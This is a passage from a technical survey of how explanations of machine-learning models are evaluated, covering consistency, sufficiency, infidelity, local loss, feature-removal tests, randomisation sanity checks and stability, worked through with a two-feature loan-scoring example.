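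Yet (1, 1) is the correct slope for all of these applicants. The slope shows how the score changes but not how high it is. Dasgupta and colleagues say that a gradient explanation must also include a constant, but the choice of constant matters. Adding the intercept of p's linear function leaves consistency at 0.70, because the intercept is −1 for everyone with a credit use below 0.6. Adding p's own score of −0.1 raises consistency to 1, but only because the decision can be read from the score.

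SHAP achieves perfect consistency in the same way. Its values add up to the difference between an applicant's score and the average score, so two applicants with identical values have identical scores and therefore the same label. A reader can therefore recover the decision from the explanation, but this does not help the reader predict what the lender would do if applicant p borrowed more.

LIME has no such guarantee. Dasgupta and colleagues use a model with two features whose label depends on whether the features have the same sign. The inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different labels, but LIME gives both the same weights, 0 for the first feature and 0.44 for the second. This happens because LIME models the probability of whichever label the input received, and near both inputs that label stays the same as long as the second feature is positive. Printing the label next to the weights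 would distinguish the two cases, but this again makes consistency look like a weak requirement, since an explainer that only repeated the label would satisfy it perfectly. Sufficiency rules this out because whether an explanation applies to an input can depend only on the input, not its label.

### Estimating them from a sample

To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and colleagues collect n inputs with their labels and explanations. For each input, let N be the number of sampled inputs that share its explanation (for consistency) or to which its explanation applies (for sufficiency), including the input itself. Let M be the number of those that also have its label. The estimate is the average of

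(M − 1) / (N − 1),

with a value of 0 whenever N = 1. The expected squared error is at most

4/n + (Σ p(π) · e^(−(n−1)·q(π)))²,

where the sum runs over all explanations π, p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π, and q(π) is the share that count towards N. The first term bounds the random variation. The second comes from explanations that the sample contains only once, and it becomes small when n is large compared with the number of different explanations. In a test where decision trees explained themselves, so that the true value was 1, the estimate for a tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 inputs to reach 0.9.

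No estimator of consistency works if explanations never repeat. For example, in an infinite set of inputs, half with each label, one explainer could give every input its own explanation. Another could pair up inputs with opposite labels and give both members of a pair the same explanation. Consistency is 1 for the first explainer and 0.5 for the second, but a finite random sample will almost certainly not contain both members of any pair, so the two explainers look identical in the sample.

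Dasgupta and colleagues compared four ways of highlighting words to explain a linear classifier of film reviews, using samples of 1,000 reviews.

| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0 | 0 |

The first three are in a sensible order, but the values are too low. With two labels, true global consistency cannot fall below 0.5, even for an explanation unrelated to the model, so 0.37 must be an underestimate. Highlighting every word has a true value of 1 on both measures, but the estimate is 0 because no two reviews are the same. A low estimate can therefore mean that the explanations are unfaithful or just that they rarely repeat.

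SHAP has the same problem because its values are long decimals. On six datasets, its estimated consistency was between 0 and 0.03, although the true value is 1. Cutting the values to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95 on the Adult data but only to 0.05 on a dataset of medieval handwriting. Keeping only the signs raised the handwriting estimate to 0.71. These higher estimates apply to the shortened explanations, which lose the guarantee because they no longer add up to the score.

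The ranking of explainers can also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into a group with more low earners and a group with more high earners, then compared the consistency of four explainers in each. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first group, at 0.93, and SHAP had the highest in the second, at 0.89.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure for attributions that needs no repeated explanations. It compares the change in score that the weights predict with the change that actually occurs. If w is the list of weights and I is a random perturbation, then

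infidelity = E[(I·w − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

A value of 0 means that the weights predict every change correctly. For p, suppose the perturbation raises or lowers credit use by 0.1, with equal probability. The gradient predicts both changes exactly, so its infidelity is 0. With steps of 0.2, the gradient still predicts the effect of the decrease correctly. For the increase, it predicts a score of 0.1, but the actual score is −0.2, so the squared error is 0.09 and the infidelity is 0.045. The best weight for these two steps is 0.25, which halves the infidelity to 0.0225, although its predictions are wrong in both directions.

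The distribution of I therefore has the same role as the neighbourhood in the fitting problem. If I is normal noise centred on zero, the weights with the lowest infidelity are SmoothGrad's average gradient at that noise level. At a noise level of 0.3, a credit-use weight of −0.11 would thus have lower infidelity than the gradient's +1, even though +1 is correct for every small change p could make. If I instead sets features to a reference value, infidelity closely resembles the deletion tests common for images.

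Like a Lipschitz constant, infidelity depends on the scale of the score. Multiplying the lender's score by ten would multiply the gradient's infidelity by a hundred. Infidelity values are comparable between explanations of the same model under the same distribution of perturbations, but rarely otherwise.

### Local loss and local mass

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg return to labels. Their pairing of a region R around x with a simple classifier g suggests two measures:

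local loss = P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R),

local mass = P(x′ in R).

An anchor's local loss is one minus its precision, and its local mass is its coverage. The gradient at p gives a linear classifier that predicts approval when credit use and income add up to more than 1. The table compares this classifier with other simple classifiers over several regions.

| Region | Simple classifier | Local loss | Local mass |
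|---|---|---|---|
| p alone | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Within 0.07 of p | refuse | 0 | 0.015 |
| Within 0.07 of p | approve if credit use is above 0.6 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Income at most 0.4 | refuse | 0 | 0.40 |
| Credit use at most 0.6 | from the gradient | 0 | 0.60 |
| Credit use at most 0.6 | refuse | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Whole square | from the gradient | 0.23 | 1 |
| Whole square | refuse | 0.27 | 1 |

For applicants with credit use up to 0.6, the gradient's classifier is always right, while refusing everyone would be wrong for 30% of them. On the whole square, the classifier is wrong for 23%, hardly better than the 27% from refusing everyone.

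A claim of accuracy means nothing unless the region is fixed first, because a provider who chooses it afterwards can always pick the single point in the first row and report a loss of 0. The third row is worse, because its region contains other applicants and its loss is still 0, but its classifier implies that p could get approved by borrowing more. The loss is 0 because the lender and this classifier both refuse everyone near p. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that a low local loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient.

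Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg choose an error threshold γ and define the explainability loss of a whole explainer as the share of inputs whose local loss is at least γ. Suppose the lender sent every applicant the linear classifier from their own gradient and claimed that it held everywhere. The local loss would be 0.23 for the 60% of applicants to the left of the bend and 0.38 for the 40% to the right. With γ = 0.3 the explainability loss is 0.4, and with γ = 0.2 it is 1. They use a threshold because an average, here 0.29, could not distinguish very bad explanations for a few people from mediocre ones for many.

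### Three concentric spheres

The lender's gradient has a large region with no errors because the classifier has only one bend and two features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which no linear explanation can have both a low loss and a large region. The inputs have d features and lie on three concentric spheres with radii 1 − α, 1 and 1 + β, where α and β are small numbers that depend on d. Each sphere holds a third of the data, spread evenly. The classifier gives one label to the inner and outer spheres and the other to the middle one.

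According to the theorem, if an explanation for an input on the outer sphere is a linear classifier on a ball containing that input, its local loss is at least 1/6 or its local mass is at most 3^(1−d).

The first alternative arises because a straight line outwards from the centre meets the three spheres in turn, and their labels alternate. A linear classifier can change its label only once along a line, so it gets at least one of the three points wrong. If a region contained the same directions from every sphere, the loss would be at least 1/3. A ball contains somewhat different parts of each sphere, so the loss could be below 1/3.

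The explanation can avoid this conflict only if its ball contains few points with one of the labels. The spheres are close together, so a ball that contains an outer point and avoids the middle sphere can contain only a small cap of the outer sphere. In high dimensions, such a cap covers almost none of the sphere's surface. The share of the surface within an angle θ of a given direction is at most half of (sin θ)^(d−1), so each additional feature multiplies this share by about sin θ. Setting sin θ = 1/3 gives the rate in the theorem.

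For two features, 3^(1−d) is 1/3, which is hardly restrictive. For ten features it is about one in 20,000, and for twenty about one in 1.2 billion. An accurate linear explanation would then describe almost no inputs besides the one it explains, and an outsider would struggle to check it because a sample would rarely contain a second input from the region.

The example is artificial, and it allows only linear explanations. The rule "further from the centre than 1 + β/2" is short, covers a third of the data and has no errors, but it is not linear. Realistic inputs also tend to lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than features, which could make the restriction much milder. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg still expect the same problem with photographs. They argue that the linear classifier implied by a SmoothGrad map would hardly work on any other natural image. This is plausible given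 how close the bends and boundaries of image classifiers are, but they did not measure it.

### Linear explanations with few features

In September 2026, Koriche and colleagues connected a measure of the fitted score with a measure of the label, for linear explanations that use only a few features. They turn each input x into a list of yes-or-no conditions, coded as +1 and −1. An explanation of f(x) is a list of weights w, at most k of them nonzero, that satisfies w·x = f(x), where f(x) can be a label of −1 or +1 or a number in between. In their example, a bank sets a customer's interest rate at 8%. The explanation attributes −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, so the two effects partly cancel.

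They call these probabilistic linear explanations and define two errors for them. If z is a random neighbour of x, then

fidelity error = E[(w·z − f(z))²/4],

relevance error = E[(f(z) − f(x))²/4 | w·z = w·x].

The fidelity error measures how well the weights fit the model over the whole neighbourhood, much as LIME does. For a classifier, the relevance error is the probability that the model gives a neighbour a different label from x even though the explanation gives both the same total. This equals one minus sufficiency if we take the explanation to apply to every input with the same total.

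Minimising the relevance error is NP^PP-hard for ReLU networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error and prove that this limits the other. Their neighbours keep each condition of x independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), where a larger σ means a smaller neighbourhood. Then

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error.

To prove the bound, let A be the event that w·z = w·x. The explanation matches the model at x, so w·z also equals f(x) on A, and both errors compare the same two numbers there. The fidelity error includes all the error on A, so it is at least P(A) times the relevance error. A occurs whenever z agrees with x on the k conditions in the explanation, which has probability (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k). The relevance error is therefore at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error. With k = 5, this factor is 4.8 at σ = 1, where about 27% of conditions change,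 and 1.3 at σ = 3.

Koriche and colleagues tested this on neural networks for 16 datasets, explaining ten inputs from each with k = 5 and σ = 1. They compared LIME with two methods of their own, one that uses an exact solver and a faster approximate one. Their two methods performed almost identically. The table shows results for the exact solver on five of the eight classification datasets.

| Dataset | Fidelity error, solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, solver | Relevance error, LIME |
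|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Postoperative patients | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.142 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |

LIME often fitted the neighbourhood better, since it does not have to match the model at x, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, LIME had a higher relevance error even with 100,000 samples than their methods had with 100. The results vary widely between inputs (on Nomao, the standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.24). A difference on one dataset is therefore weak evidence, but the consistent result across datasets is hard to attribute to chance.

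The relevance error usually depends on which conditions the explanation includes, not on how large their weights are. Fitted weights rarely cancel exactly, so a neighbour usually has the same total as x only if it shares all the conditions with non-zero weights. In that case, LIME's higher error means that it chose conditions that determine the label less well. The fidelity error tests whether −3 and +11 are the right weights, but it has a weakness here: changing each condition independently can create impossible neighbours, such as a person in two income brackets at once.

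### Explanations simpler than the model

All these measures allow some error, and a complexity-gap theorem shows why an explanation of a whole model usually must contain some. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then the explanation g differs from the model f on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the short program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

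This is a precise version of Jacovi and Goldberg's point that a shorter explanation must leave something out. But the theorem does not limit how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or determine where they are. Suppose the lender's classifier had the stray approved square around (0.5, 0.35), and an explanation described the V correctly but omitted the square. The explanation would be simpler than the classifier and wrong for 0.04% of applicants, which matters only if p is one of them.

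The theorem is also hard to apply to a particular network. A network with millions of weights may compute a function that a much shorter program could also compute, so a short explanation of it could be perfect. Counting the weights therefore does not settle whether a network's explanations must contain errors, and, as Rao notes, no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem also does not rule out a simple explanation that is exact within a region. For example, the gradient's classifier is exact up to a credit use of 0.6.

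## Tests that remove features or randomise the model

We know the lender's formula, so we can check any explanation of it by calculation. For a network that classifies photographs, nobody knows how much each pixel contributed, so researchers change the input or the network and check whether the output, or the explanation, responds as it should.

### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two tests for saliency maps. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the prediction depends on the highest-ranked pixels, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from an image with little detail and adds pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a fast rise and a large area.

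These tests do not rely on a person's idea of what the classifier should look at. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that highlights the road would then be right, although it would fail a comparison with a hand-drawn outline of the car. But both tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so two maps with the same ranking get the same result, even if the numbers in one are badly wrong.

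The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant grey for deletion, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They start from a blurred copy of the image for insertion, because sharp-edged patches on a plain canvas can create false evidence, such as an oval patch that might look like a balloon.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the input itself, while insertion starts from a distant image, which in that paper is black. Sharp maps tend to do better at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion. RISE did especially well at insertion, while the 2022 paper's own method did best at deletion.

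### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. An explanation here is a rationale R, a set of words taken from the input x. If m is the probability of the label that the model originally predicted, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without R),

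sufficiency = m(x) − m(R alone).

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the rationale weakens the prediction. Sufficiency is low when the rationale alone nearly preserves the prediction, so a lower sufficiency score is better.

This sufficiency differs from that of Dasgupta and colleagues, which is a probability based on comparing the labels of different inputs to which an explanation applies. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "sufficiency" for the requirement that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction, which Dasgupta and colleagues call consistency.

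Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test different claims. Suppose a film review contains both "excellent" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for the model to label it positive. A rationale of "excellent" alone has near-perfect sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because the model still predicts a positive label from "superb" when "excellent" is removed.

The reverse can happen with the lender. An applicant at (0.5, 0.8) has a score of 0.3 and gets approved. Setting only credit use to 0 lowers the score to −0.2, so the approval depends on credit use. Setting only income to 0 lowers the score to −0.5, so credit use alone is not enough for approval.

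*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) looks at evidence that language models quote for their own answers. It interprets good sufficiency with low comprehensiveness as a sign that the quote is a tidy justification and does not reflect the model's actual cues. The review shows another possibility, that the quoted words are one of several real cues.

Longer rationales also have an advantage, because removing more words usually changes the model's output more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore matches the number of removed words before comparing methods. It also counts label changes instead of measuring changes in probability. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) averages over several lengths, from one to five tokens (words or parts of words) in short texts and from 1% to 5% of the tokens in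 long ones.

### The replacement value

When we remove a number from a loan application, we have to put another number in its place. The table shows how far p's score of −0.1 falls when we replace one feature and keep the other. A negative drop means the score rises.

| Replacement value | Drop for credit use | Drop for income | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | credit use |
| Mean of all applicants (0.5 for both) | 0 | −0.1 | income |
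| Mean of approved applicants (0.5 and 0.8) | 0 | −0.4 | income |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | credit use |

Credit use has the largest effect when features are replaced with 0, and income has the largest effect when they are replaced with their means. Replacing p's credit use with the mean has no effect because it is already average. Credit use would therefore appear irrelevant to p's score in a test that uses the mean, although moving it to either end of its range lowers the score.

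The direction of the effects also matters, because a feature should count as a reason for p's refusal only if removing it weakens the case for refusing. Setting either feature to 0 strengthens that case, so neither would count as a reason. Replacing income with either mean weakens the case, which makes income the reason.

The setting can sometimes narrow the choice of reference, though no convention does this for a grey pixel. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines the notices that US lenders must send to refused applicants, listing the principal reasons. Official guidance requires no single method, but gives the examples of comparing the applicant with the average applicant or with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo uses an approved reference profile. Under all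 three comparisons, income would be the main reason for p's refusal.

### Removing features and retraining

Removing many features can also produce inputs unlike the classifier's training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network classified 76.68% of normal images correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. New networks trained on images with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

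Their alternative is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Compare their test accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

A method passes if its removals reduce accuracy more than random removals do. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until the removals reached the informative features.

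On three photograph datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did no better than random removal, even though SmoothGrad averages 15 estimates. Two variants, VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares each estimate before averaging, did far better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar weakness on CIFAR-10, where networks kept their accuracy until Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation had removed 70% of the pixels, while Grad-CAM did much better.

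The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose an explanation ranks credit use first for every applicant. ROAR would remove credit use and train a new classifier to predict the lender's decisions from income alone. The best classifier approves incomes above 0.73 and matches about 84% of the decisions, but its boundary is a horizontal line, while the lender's is a V. If ROAR removes income instead, the best classifier matches only 74.5%, so explanations that rank income first score better on the test. Yet above a credit use of 0.6, the lender's score changes twice as fast with credit use as with income.

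ROAR can also penalise a completely faithful explanation. Suppose each application listed both annual and monthly income, and the lender's classifier used only the annual figure. An explanation that named annual income would be right, but a classifier retrained without the annual figure could use the monthly one and lose no accuracy. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR more as an indicator of which features matter in the dataset.

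Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model, and they test several levels of removal to detect redundancy. This is a reasonable defence of a positive result, but a method that fails the test may still have described the original network correctly.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

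An explanation that stays the same when the model changes completely cannot be describing what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests based on this idea. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, working from the output back to the first layer, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network's accuracy on new images is no better than chance, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

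The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird in the original photograph remained visible in their maps after randomisation because both methods multiply by the input, but the signs of the attributions changed so much that the signed rankings soon had no correlation with the originals.

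Guided backpropagation works like the gradient, except that it discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU neuron. In the lender's network, the neuron for heavy borrowing has an output weight of −3. The method discards this value and returns (1, 1) for every applicant inside the square, including those with a credit use above 0.6, whose true gradient is (−2, 1). Changing the weight to −30 would leave the explanation the same.

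Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces images much like some saliency maps. A map can therefore look convincing because it outlines the object, regardless of what the network has learned.

Passing the tests shows only that an explanation depends on the weights or the labels. A method that returned the gradient with every sign reversed would pass as easily as the gradient, but it would give the wrong direction for every effect.

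### Criticisms of randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map might reasonably highlight it for both a trained and a random network. They built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network would differ from the map for a random one. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, and each reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each network, and its maps differed from those of a random network.

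In another task, two photographs appeared side by side and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random network. The evidence is limited to example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warn against, and the network for paired photographs was only about 77% accurate. Still, the result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to choose between methods.

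Noise also passes randomisation tests easily. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined SSIM, a common measure of similarity between images. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, and independent maps of random noise do not vary together. A method that ignored the model and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get one of the best possible scores. Gradients of ReLU networks often resemble noise, which improves their scores on this test.

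Randomising from the output downwards also leaves part of the model intact until the last step. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should still give that patch a low value. Similarly, if we randomise only the lender's three output weights, the score can still bend only at a credit use of 0.6. This objection no longer applies once all the layers are random, and even then guided backpropagation changed little.

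Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one that covers parts of an image with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test, but on the blurring test it and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients. The ranking of explanation methods can therefore reverse from one test to the other.

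Researchers still use randomisation, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all the layers and leaves out SSIM because of these criticisms. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among several. After it randomised the last three layers of an image classifier, maps from one method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but an SSIM of only about 0.5. Cosine similarity can be high for smooth maps with no negative values even when they highlight different places. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps built into an image classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with those produced after randomisation, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. However, the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

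Randomisation has also exposed a weakness in tests of explanations for language models. A sparse autoencoder splits a language model's internal activity into many features, and researchers score a written description of a feature by how well it predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for trained and randomised models, so a high score does not show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

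### Tests with known answers

Researchers can edit a model so that they know its reasons, instead of building a task around the right answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this to test metrics for written explanations. It edits one copy of a language model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" to the same question, but for different reasons. An explanation that cites Berlin is faithful only to the first copy, so a good metric should give it a better score for that copy.

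This test is more demanding than comparing real explanations with random ones, because both explanations in each pair are coherent and support the same answer. It works only if the edit changed the model's reasoning as intended. The pairs also need careful selection, since some explanations are true of both copies.

Even complete knowledge of a model may not determine a unique attribution. For p's income, the gradient and the SHAP value have opposite signs, and both are correct. Tests with known answers work best for identifying explanations that attribute a prediction to something the model did not use. Testing the attribution values themselves also requires deciding what those values mean.

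### Agreement between tests

In November 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proved that for any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the two measures rank in opposite orders. It sorts eight common measures by what they require: that attributions predict or track changes in the score, that disturbing the named features changes the score, or that the score is preserved when only the other features are changed or removed. On this view, the measures disagree because they test different claims, so refining them would not make them agree.

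The proof shows that reversals can happen but doesn't show how often. Experiments suggest that the choice of test matters in practice. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) explained several models that predicted house prices about equally well. SHAP violated a basic faithfulness requirement in 6% of cases and a requirement that attributions respond proportionally in 51%. On wine-quality data, the figures were 26% and 70%. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) proposes a new form of Integrated Gradients that clearly improves one score across six image classifiers but is only competitive with existing methods on infidelity and on areas under perturbation curves.

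Evidence from language models is also mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features with the effects of steering (artificially changing a feature while the model runs). For a linear classifier that reads these features, SHAP's importance values had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects. SHAP's signs had almost no correlation with the direction of the effects (−0.05), while the classifier's plain weights had a correlation of 0.41. This may be because a weight is a slope, while a SHAP value is a comparison with a baseline. Steering only the last token gave higher importance correlations than steering all tokens.

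Scores from different models are hard to compare even when the explanation method and the test stay the same. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a classifier of human-rights cases with and without a penalty designed to reduce stereotypes. The penalty left classification performance unchanged but worsened the sufficiency of SHAP explanations in all five training runs. A control penalty with shuffled word pairs had the same effect. Sufficiency scores cannot show whether SHAP describes the new models less accurately or the new models react differently to text with most of its words missing.

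## Whether similar inputs get similar explanations

Two loan applicants who differ only slightly would expect the lender to give them similar reasons. An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. This is easy to test by changing an input slightly, running the method again and comparing the results. The test requires no known correct explanation or replacement value. However, a stable method can give similar inputs the same false explanation, and a true explanation can change abruptly after a small change in the input.

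### Three measures of stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, apply the idea of a Lipschitz constant to explanations instead of scores. If e(x) is the list of attributions for x, they search for the nearby input x′ that gives the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where x′ can be any input within a distance ε of x. Some features, such as the type of criminal charge, have no values in between. For these they use a weaker version that compares x only with real cases in the data.

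This ratio has no upper limit for the lender's gradient. Two applicants on either side of the bend at a credit use of 0.6 have the gradients (1, 1) and (−2, 1), which differ by 3 however close the applicants are. Yeh and colleagues, who also proposed infidelity, leave out the division and measure

max-sensitivity = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x.

For applicant p, at (0.5, 0.4), the gradient's max-sensitivity is 0 when r = 0.05 and 3 when r = 0.15. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do, and it can be estimated by random sampling.

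Both measures depend on the worst neighbour, which may be very unusual. Khan and colleagues extend the idea of astuteness from classifiers to explanations. Explainer astuteness is the probability that two nearby inputs drawn from the data get explanations whose difference is at most λ times the distance between them:

A = P[d(e(x), e(x′)) ≤ λ · d(x, x′) | d(x, x′) ≤ r].

With r = 0.05 and applicants spread evenly over the square, about 98% of pairs lie on the same side of the lender's bend and have identical gradients. The other pairs fail for any λ below 60, so the gradient's astuteness is about 98% for all of those values.

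All three measures depend on the scale of the attributions. Halving every attribution would halve the first two measures and either raise astuteness or leave it unchanged, even though the ranking of the features would stay the same. Comparisons between explanation methods that use different scales are therefore unreliable.

### Early findings

In the first experiments, popular methods were often unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explained a network's classification of a dog photograph, then searched for a slightly altered copy with a very different explanation. The network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one image and 0.7307 for the other, but the gradient maps bore little resemblance to each other. Small changes to images of handwritten digits affected the explanations from every method, and LIME's most of all. Part of LIME's instability may be sampling noise.

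Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important were still in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps stayed largely intact, so a person might notice less difference than they would expect from the 30% figure. Changes chosen to disturb the explanation had a much larger effect than the random ones.

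Ghorbani and colleagues trace this instability to two causes: the network's score is not linear, and images have many pixels. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by about Hδ. In a linear model H is zero and the gradient never changes. For a single neuron with score g(w·x), the gradient changes by a proportion of

(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

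Tiny changes to many features can add up in w·δ. Suppose w has length 1 and its d entries are all the same size. Changing each feature by ε in the direction that increases w·δ makes w·δ equal to ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so w·δ would be about 55ε. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found explanations of these small images more stable than those of larger photographs.

They also point out that the two conflicting gradient maps are both correct. Each map describes how the score responds to tiny changes at its own input, and the network responds differently at the two inputs.

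### Curvature limits how fast a gradient can turn

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, studied changes to an image that leave the network's output nearly constant. They found that barely visible changes of this kind could give the image an entirely different explanation, for all six explanation methods they tried. For the gradient, they prove a limit on how much the explanation can change. The argument goes as follows:

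1. Take all the inputs with the same score as x. They form a surface, which for the lender is a V parallel to the decision boundary.
2. The score does not change along this surface, so the gradient has no component along it. The gradient must therefore be perpendicular to the surface.
3. Divide the gradient by its length to get n(x). This keeps the relative importance of the features, and n(x) changes only where the surface turns.
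4. Per unit of distance along the surface, n(x) changes by at most κ, the largest principal curvature, ignoring its sign.
5. Add up these changes along the shortest path on the surface from x to x′.

If d_S(x, x′) is the length of that path, then

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ κ · d_S(x, x′).

The gradient can therefore change a lot between two similar inputs, either because the surface turns sharply or because it folds so much that the path along it is far longer than the straight line between the inputs.

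In a ReLU network the surface has sharp folds, where the curvature is infinite. At the lender's bend, n(x) jumps by 1.62 over no distance at all. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for networks that replace ReLU with a smooth function called softplus,

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)),

which approaches ReLU as β grows. They show that κ is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights, provided the gradient's length stays above some minimum. A smaller β therefore gives a lower limit on how fast the gradient can turn.

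The theorem covers only pairs of inputs with equal scores, and only the gradient. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a simpler limit for any two inputs, but only for a network with a single neuron. If its score is g(w·x), then

‖∇s(x) − ∇s(x′)‖ ≤ max|g″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − x′‖.

The limit for Integrated Gradients also includes the slope of g, because the method multiplies an average gradient by how far the input is from the baseline, and moving the input changes both.

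### The model's steepness limits how fast SHAP values can change

SHAP values depend on differences in the model's score rather than on its slope, so a sharp bend affects them less. Applicants at (0.59, 0.40) and (0.61, 0.40) lie on opposite sides of the lender's bend, but their SHAP values for credit use are +0.33 and +0.32, and both have a value of −0.10 for income. The explanations differ by 0.01, half the distance between the applicants. Khan and colleagues prove a general limit on such differences that depends only on the score's Lipschitz constant.

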